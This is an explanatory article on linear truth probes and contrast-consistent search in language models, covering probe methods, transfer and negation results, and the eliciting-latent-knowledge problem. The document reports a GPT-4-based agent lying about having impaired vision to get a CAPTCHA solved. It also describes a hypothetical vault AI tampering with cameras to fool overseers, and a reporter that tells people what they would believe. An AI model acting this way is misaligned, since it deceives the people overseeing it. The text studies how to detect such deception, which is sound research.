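# Linear Truth Probes and Contrast-Consistent Search in Language Models

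## Activations, linear probes and why truth is hard to label

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make the prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses some of these activations to guess a property of the text. Researchers who probe for truth use the term "truth direction" for a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Language models output a fair amount of false text, and a probe might offer a check that doesn't rely on the model's own answer. Most probes learn from statements that people have already labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method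 that doesn't need these labels. Researchers have since disagreed about what CCS finds.

### From text to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The split has little to do with meaning. The model then looks up a vector for each token, usually a list of several thousand numbers learned during training.

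A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two jobs. Attention brings information from other positions in the text into the position at hand. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and drop the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position on its own. Neither job replaces the vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay it out, each adds its output to what is already there:

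new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model has four hundred of them, so anyone training a probe has to choose which layer and token to use.

Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token, because in a model that generates text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the activation over "Chicago" can't contain anything about the word "Canada", which comes later. The activation over the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, though one has to test whether it does.

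Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested it by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the Chicago sentence and asked for an answer, TRUE or FALSE. Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time. As expected, the answer shifted towards TRUE when they copied activations at the city name or at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It also shifted when they copied activations between those two points, at the last word of the sentence and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the model stores the truth of the statement there.

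Where a model stores the information varies a lot from model to model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles and then set chosen activations to zero. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the activations at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. Erasing them ruined the answer, and erasing everything else didn't. The same was true in one of twenty-four layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's layers. The last token is a reasonable first place to look, but a poor result there may only mean that the information is somewhere else.

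### The probe itself

Call the chosen activation x. A linear probe has one weight for each number in x, which together make up a vector w, and one extra number b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up, and squashes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, large positive totals give values near 1, and large negative totals give values near 0. The points where the total is exactly 0 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the truth direction in this way, as the perpendicular to a flat boundary with true statements on one side and false ones on the other.

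Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how a linear probe works. The four invented activations below are scored by a probe with weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −4.5.

| Statement | Activation | w·x + b | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Seven is larger than two | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
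| Two is larger than seven | (1, −1) | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The probe classifies all four correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. In this toy example, truth affects both coordinates, and the topic (cities or numbers) also affects the second.

### Three ways to get the weights

The weights above are the difference between the class means. The two true statements average (3, 1) and the two false ones average (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 1). Setting b to −4.5 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built this way a mass-mean probe.

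Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. If a flat boundary can separate the examples and nothing limits the size of the weights, the search moves towards the boundary with the widest gap. Here the true statements all have a first coordinate of 3 and the false ones a first coordinate of 1, so the widest gap is around the vertical line at 2, and w ends up pointing along (1, 0). This gives the second coordinate no weight, even though truth affects it.

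Marks and Tegmark object to logistic regression for this reason. Because the topic also changes the second coordinate, logistic regression treats that coordinate as interference and avoids relying on it. The resulting probe classifies more data of the same kind well, but it describes less accurately how truth changes an activation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, without using the labels. For the four points in the table, that direction is roughly (0.6, 0.8), which happens to separate true from false. If the effect of the topic were three times as large, the activations would be (3, 4), (3, −2), (1, 3) and (1, −3). The direction of greatest variation would then be almost vertical, and PCA would separate cities from numbers instead. Even when PCA does separate true from false, it doesn't show which group is true.

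Both outcomes occur in real models. For statements that share a template and topic, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components of activations in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. When they used the activation over the last word instead of the punctuation, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

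### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of examples a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cut-off score that separates true from false. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

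The tripled example shows how accuracy and AUROC can differ. Under w = (2, 1), before adding b, the true statements score 10 and 4 and the false ones score 5 and −1. A cut-off of 4.5 classifies two of the four correctly, so accuracy is 50%. But the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because no single cut-off is comparable across different kinds of probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. However, anyone acting on a probe's output still needs a cut-off, which AUROC doesn't provide.

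Transfer is a probe's performance on a kind of data it never trained on, such as sentences about numbers for a probe trained on sentences about cities. It matters more than the score on familiar data, because many other properties correlate with truth in any one dataset. Marks and Tegmark measured one such property, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Its correlation with truth is 0.85 for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for negated sentences, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect likely text would therefore score well on the plain sentences and worse than chance on the negated ones.

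### What a good score means

The usual citation for the technique is *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which gave it its name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two earlier papers, from 2015, that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio studied image recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations, without letting the classifiers' training change the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

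That result is possible because later layers make information about the image easier to extract, even though they can't contain more of it than the earlier layers that feed them. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of the image file as raw code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but it's no help to somebody standing in front of the lion. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

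A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately from the model, without reference to what the model does next. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could recover a linguistic property from models even though it made no difference to the task in their training data. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Showing that the model uses the information requires altering the activation and checking whether the output changes.

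A probe's high accuracy can also come partly from something other than the model's training. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut a linear classifier's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it could be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

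### Four things that go by the name of truth

The statement "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is false, but many people believe it. A model trained on what people write might have an internal state that marks the statement as false, one that marks it as something people commonly say, or both. Depending on the prompt, the model might output either "true" or "false".

There are four separate questions: whether a statement is true, whether people think it true, whether the model represents it as true, and whether the model says it. In practice, the answers can differ. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters can learn errors the raters don't catch. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that simply asking a model what it thinks has the same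 problem, because people often write false things and the most likely continuation of a text therefore isn't always true. A model's output can also differ from whatever it represents as true. Marks and Tegmark cite a case in which an agent built on GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person that it had impaired vision.

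Truth probing targets the third of these answers, what the model represents, using labels that come from the second, what people think. (Whether such a representation should be called a "belief" is a separate dispute.) All four answers agree for "Paris is in France", so a probe that scores 100% on such sentences could be tracking any of them. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements so they could be fairly confident the model had learned the facts. That was sensible for their question, but it also means that truth and human opinion coincide almost perfectly in their data.

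### Eliciting latent knowledge

Nobody can correctly label a statement while human opinion about it is still wrong, so the obvious fix of training on such statements isn't available. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, builds a research problem around this difficulty.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that guards a diamond. One part of the AI system that runs it predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The problem is how to get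 that information out of the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues start with the natural approach of attaching a "reporter" to the predictor and training it to answer questions about scenes that people can judge with confidence, in the hope that it stays honest on scenes that they can't. They find this plausible on its face, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter only has to translate. They call a reporter that does so a direct translator. But a different reporter, which they call the human simulator, would pass the same training by working out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and reporting that.

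The two reporters give identical answers on every scene that people judge correctly, so training on those scenes doesn't favor the honest one. Labelling mistakes make this worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better. In the scenes that matter, where the diamond is gone but the camera shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it's gone, while the human simulator answers that it's there. More labels of the same kind don't help, because the labellers would get those scenes wrong too. Extra cameras only delay the problem, because the owner has to keep improving them to stay ahead of a system that searches for plans they can't catch.

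The argument doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they leave open which reporter ordinary training would produce. Burns and colleagues treated the same problem as an empirical one and studied it using the models available at the time.

The same worry applies to linear probes, which are about the simplest kind of reporter. Suppose a model's activations contain one direction for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether a person would think so. Labels from easy cases fit both directions. CCS trains without labels, so human labeling mistakes no longer favor the second direction, but CCS can still find it.

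## Probes trained on statements labelled true or false

Researchers train most truth probes on labels despite this problem, because labels let them check whether a probe works at all. A good score on familiar data proves little, so they have tested probes on data increasingly unlike the training data. They tried new topics first, then sentences containing the word "not", on which the early classifiers failed badly.

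### Six topics and a small neural network

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that to predict what comes after a sentence, a language model needs some record of whether the sentence is true. For example, a writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

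The same model could still produce the false sentence, because it picks one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but few endings make it true. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 this opening in early 2023, it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is the second largest.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics, they generated true sentences from tables of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by substituting a value from another row. ChatGPT wrote the sixth set, on scientific facts, along with the opposite of each fact. Two people checked this set and removed 48 sentences that at least one of them doubted.

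Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small neural network, not a linear probe. It has three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, and takes the activation at the last token as its input. A network can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can, so we can infer less from its success about how simply the model represents the information. To test whether the classifier was just memorizing, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and trained it again. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 63%.

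Each of the six topics was held out in turn for testing, and the probe was trained on the other five. Five of the 32 layers were tried in each of two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, and the results are for the best layer in each model.

| Topic left out | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
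| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The averages are slightly inflated, because the best layer was chosen using the test scores. At the last layer they were 64% and 71%. The alternatives still did much worse. Showing OPT a few labeled examples and asking it whether a new statement was true gave 54%, as did training the same classifier on vectors from BERT, an older language model.

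Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which three people then labeled. The classifier's accuracy on these was only 64%, even at the best layer. Most of the shortfall came from the cut-off, since the classifier called about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. The AUROC was 0.76, and accuracy rose to 71% when they used some of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off. The labels were also less reliable than before. All three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it's true in winter. Asking GPT-4 about the same sentences worked better than reading OPT's activations, with 84% accuracy.

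### Adding the word "not"

Nearly all of these sentences are affirmative, but a truth detector should also work on negated ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the sentences about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example.

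The classifier was tested twice. For the first test, it was trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics. The second test was made easier by adding to the training data. Before being tested on negated facts, the classifier was trained on all the affirmative sentences, including the affirmative versions of the facts in the test, plus 550 negated sentences about companies. For the test on negated sentences about companies, the negated facts were used in training instead. Each result comes from the best of ten classifiers, which also helps the method.

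| Test sentences | Layer 60 (last) | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts, first test | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, easier test | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies, first test | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, easier test | 57% | 63% | 60% |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so a classifier with no information would score about 50%. The classifier scored 37% because it had found something that distinguishes the sentences, but tended to give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the correct label for "The earth orbits the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

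I find no way around the first test, but the easier one is less damning than it looks.

The training set had 550 negated sentences and roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so the classifier could do well in training while making almost no use of the negated sentences. All three layers are also in the last part of the network, whereas Azaria and Mitchell got their best LLaMA results from the middle layers.

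### Cleaner statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark returned to linear probes and wrote simpler statements. Each of their main datasets follows a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y". The city and translation datasets also have versions with "not". To remove shortcuts, they picked the wrong countries for false city statements at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Some further test sets join two city statements with "and" or "or". Others come from earlier collections, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies.

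They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the 13B model, they took the activation at layer 15 at the full stop.

True and false statements separated more clearly in larger models. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the number comparisons for the 7B model, the points clustered by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so the true statements of one kind were on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

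A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers, and finally the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A more abstract feature, closer to truth, would then dominate in later layers.

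To test transfer, they trained probes on one or two datasets and scored them on the others. They compared three methods: logistic regression, difference of means and CCS. On new data, the difference-of-means probe uses the plain direction w. On held-out statements from the training dataset, they also correct for the way the coordinates vary together:

p = sigmoid(w·Σ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together within the true and false groups. This version places the boundary better for data similar to the training data, and still uses w as the estimate of the truth direction.

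In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods. Difference-of-means probes did worse than the others in the 7B model and about as well in the two larger models.

Training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer on average. When the training statements were about cities, most of the gain was on negated statements about translations, so what the probe learned about "not" on one topic carried over to another. However, in the 70B model, the difference-of-means probe trained on plain and negated cities statements did poorly overall across the test sets, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

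They also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. They trained probes on nonfactual passages, labeled by whether the last token was a likely one. These probes worked on the plain Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, and did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. Likelihood therefore can't explain everything the truth probes pick up. (Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' answers by shifting activations along these directions, which is evidence of a different kind.)

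### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more exact account of why negation causes trouble. As *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) sums it up, they found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the activations instead of a single direction. One direction, G, separates true from false in general. The other, F, flips with polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. For statements on one topic:

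activation ≈ m + t·G + t·p·F

Here m is the average activation for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

The product t·p is the truth value that the sentence would have with any "not" removed. It is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. F therefore behaves like Marks and Tegmark's close association.

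Suppose m is zero, G is (1, 0) and F is (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two affirmative statements below has the weights (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A probe trained on all four statements has the weights (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). Both probes classify a statement as true if its score is positive.

| Statement | Actually true? | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
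|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. This is unavoidable because p is always +1 for affirmative statements, so G and F are indistinguishable in its training data. The second probe classifies every statement correctly because F cancels out when half of the statements are negated.

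The failure doesn't have to be this extreme. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along G + F, and a true negated statement sits at G − F. The score is therefore proportional to

(G + F)·(G − F) = |G|² − |F|²

Plain statements separate along G + F and negated ones along G − F. A probe trained on plain statements therefore carries over to negated ones if G is longer than F. If F is longer, its labels are reversed, and if the two are about equal, it does little better than guessing. The same formula covers the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13B model: the two directions are nearly opposite when F is much longer than G, at right angles when G and F are equally long, and nearly the same when G is much longer.

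This account makes the negation failure look much less serious than it did in 2023. A probe can fail on negated statements even when the model represents truth in a general way, because the probe's training data didn't distinguish G from F. The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. G isn't necessarily truth, however, because it is whatever remains after balancing the data for polarity and could include other features.

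### How far wording alone predicts the label

A probe has access to the text through the activations, so some of its accuracy could come from patterns that anyone could find in the words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. Garg trained classifiers on fragments of each statement (single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters) without using a language model at all. Their accuracy gives a floor for judging a probe:

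share of the gap closed = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For truth, Garg sets the ceiling at 1, since a statement and enough knowledge of the world determine the answer.

In most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, wording alone doesn't predict whether a statement is true. A classifier that sees only the wording scores 0.46 on cities and 0.53 on companies, where guessing gives 0.50. But it scores 0.99 on "larger than" and 0.97 on "smaller than". All the numbers in those two datasets are between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a sentence that starts with "ninety-six is larger" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this without comparing the two numbers. A high probe score within either dataset is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects truth.

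Transfer is a better test, because a shortcut that works on one dataset often fails on another. Garg compared the accuracies of the wording-only classifiers with those Marks and Tegmark had published for their difference-of-means probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
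| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes in the top row score 0.97, which closes about 94% of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect score of 1. Shared wording does not explain why the probes transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary.

The row below it is even stronger evidence. Garg's classifiers contain no information that "nariz" means "nose", so a probe can beat them just by detecting which words belong together. But a probe that only detected likely text should fail on negated translations, where the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89. The truth probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on these translations.

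The results in the bottom two rows, where the training data is of one kind only, look very different. A wording-only classifier trained on "larger than" learns that a big number at the start means "true". That rule is always wrong for "smaller than", so the classifier scores 0.00. The 13B probe does almost the same thing. It scores 0.07, and reversing its verdicts would raise that to 0.93, so it had picked up a feature whose relation to truth flips between the two kinds of comparison. The 70B probe, at 0.55, is close to guessing. Marks and Tegmark's plots for that model show true and false statements separating in the same direction for both kinds, but a probe trained on one kind evidently isn't guaranteed to find that direction.

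(The wording-only score of 0.35 on negated cities has a duller explanation. The classifier had memorized some city–country pairs, which reappear in the negated set with the opposite label. A simpler classifier that didn't memorize them scored 0.47.)

Larger models don't always do better on negated statements. On the negated cities, the 13B probe scores 0.75 and the 70B probe 0.37, which is about as bad as Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers. In 2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested the hypothesis that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Its experiments used four types of probe, six topics, and models from Llama-2-7B up to Llama-3.1-70B, always training on affirmative statements and testing on their negations. According to Adarsh and colleagues, the experiments found that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models. LLaMA-2-70B's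 low score doesn't rule this out, since a model with more parameters isn't necessarily more capable. Where possible, adding negated statements to the training data is an easier solution than waiting for a better model.

### When a statement has text around it

All of these probes take statements one at a time, but in practice a statement usually comes in the middle of a document or conversation. Azaria and Mitchell saw this as a limitation, because the activation at the end of a long answer could reflect both correct and incorrect sentences before it. They suggested subtracting the activation at the end of the previous sentence, but didn't test the idea.

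Adarsh and colleagues measured what surrounding text does, using four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their statements came with relevant passages, including fact-checks, film synopses and descriptions of companies. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support it or refute it, with or without the passage. They recorded the activation just before the model began to write. Subtracting the activation for the false completion from the one for the true completion gave a "truth vector", v. They then compared the vectors with and without context in two ways:

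angle = arccos( v_context·v_alone / (|v_context| |v_alone|) )

relative magnitude = |v_context|² / |v_alone|²

The two vectors were close to perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers and was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it either levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and the data, but it never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

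Context usually made the vector slightly longer as well. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the relative magnitude was 1.18 for statements about disputed borders. The formula squares the lengths, so the vector was about 9% longer.

Calling v a truth vector is questionable, because the angle and length ratio measured here don't depend on which statements are true. For a true statement, v is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false one it's the other way round. Reversing every truth label in the dataset would change the sign of both vectors for each statement, but not the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. These measurements show how context changes the difference between being about to support a statement and being about to refute it, which may or may not be the direction that the other studies found.

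If context rotates the direction that ordinary probes use, a fixed probe loses accuracy gradually. It captures the true–false separation multiplied by the cosine of the angle of rotation, so a 60-degree rotation would halve the separation it captures and a 90-degree rotation would eliminate it. The probe could still work after a moderate rotation if other differences between the activations didn't obscure the remaining separation. Adarsh and colleagues report that the probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which were trained on plain factual statements, generalized to questions about a given passage and to summaries. This is encouraging for using such probes on real text, although statements in a long conversation may be harder to classify.

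### The labels come from people

Experiments with labeled statements are good at ruling out a specific property that a probe might be tracking instead of truth, as long as someone can write and correctly label statements where that property and truth differ. Negated translations can rule out the likelihood of the text, and transfer from statements about numbers to statements about Spanish can rule out wording. By 2026, researchers had explained why probes failed on negated statements and found a remedy, and probes had passed transfer tests that neither wording nor likelihood could explain. Bajwa and Poesio cite Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism as their reason for evaluating probes mainly on unfamiliar data.

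Some rival properties are much harder to exclude in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would have passed their original tests, including "true and easy to verify online", "believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". They point out that a probe learns to predict the label. To get usable labels, researchers have to avoid statements like "France is hexagonal" or claims about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment, which leaves statements on which truth and informed opinion agree.

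Wrong labels favor rivals like these, just as they favor the human simulator. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but false by many scientists' count. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a probe with more than two classes, so statements don't all have to be classed as "true" or "false", but a person still has to decide which class each training statement belongs to.

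If doctors labelled enough statements like the one about knuckles and arthritis, their labels could show that a probe only tracks popular belief. But a probe that tracks what doctors think would match those labels even where doctors are wrong, so the labels could not show that it tracks medical opinion rather than truth.

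## How contrast-consistent search works

Exactly one of the statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is true, and you can see this without knowing where Paris is. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on this fact instead of labels. It searches for a probe that assigns a high probability of truth to one statement in each such pair and a low probability to the other. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to fit this pattern, so a probe that fits it might well be tracking truth. Later critics disputed this reasoning.

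### Contrast pairs

CCS turns each yes-no question in a list into two texts, one with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). These two texts are a contrast pair. One of them is correct, but CCS can be used without knowing which.

Other answers work too, as long as they exclude each other. For movie reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." was positive or negative, then added "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other. One of their datasets sorts texts into 14 topics, so they offered the correct topic and a random wrong one as choices 1 and 2, in random order. (Building those pairs takes a label, but CCS doesn't use it afterwards.)

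The method then runs the language model on both texts, without changing its weights, and records the activation at the last token, which is part of the answer. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer. Some of their models, such as T5, have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. They gave the encoder both the question and the proposed answer, because with the question alone its activations would be identical for both halves of a pair.

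### Removing the effect of "Yes" and "No"

The two activations in a pair should differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference due to truth is of interest, but the difference due to the last word could easily be larger. In the invented activations below, the first coordinate depends on truth and the second on the last word.

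| Text | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−1, −5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is Paris in Japan? Yes | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is Paris in Japan? No | (1, −5) | (1, 0) |

A probe with weights (0, 1) on the original activations would give both "Yes" texts a probability of 0.99 and both "No" texts 0.01. The two probabilities for each question are confident and sum to 1, which is all that CCS requires, but the probe would choose "Yes" for every question.

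To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They then do the same for the "No" texts:

normalized x+ = x+ − (mean of all x+)

normalized x− = x− − (mean of all x−)

In the table, the two means are (0, 5) and (0, −5), and subtracting each from its own half leaves only the effect of truth. The halves need separate means because the mean of all four activations is (0, 0), and subtracting that would change nothing. This requires no truth labels, because it's obvious which texts end in "Yes".

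Burns and colleagues normalize each prompt wording separately. They also rescale the activations, but they found this less essential.

Subtracting a mean removes only the average effect of the last word. If "Yes" affects the activation more after some questions than after others, part of its effect remains. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes normalization as only a partial fix.

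### The loss

CCS then applies an ordinary linear probe, p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), to each normalized activation. Instead of fitting w and b to labels, it adjusts them to minimize a loss, a number that measures how far the probe's outputs are from what CCS wants. The loss for one pair has two parts:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all pairs.

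Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The two should add up to 1, so a probability of 0.2 for "No" implies 0.8 for "Yes". The probe is off by 0.1, and the consistency loss is the square of that, 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2, which is 0.04. The total loss is 0.05. The table compares this with other outputs.

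| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why Burns and colleagues use both parts of the loss. A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, or on the confidence loss alone by calling every text false. Both of these useless probes have a high total loss.

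The fourth row is the best that a probe can do if it ignores its input and always outputs the same probability p. Its loss is then

(2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 blog post that reran some of the CCS experiments, uses this as a yardstick. As *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out, a probe with a loss above 0.2 on new questions is doing worse, by CCS's own measure, than one that ignores its input.

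It may seem odd that the best constant is 0.4 and not 0.5. The confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1, so calling both texts false costs 1 and calling both true costs 2. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this bias and replaced the confidence loss with

min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

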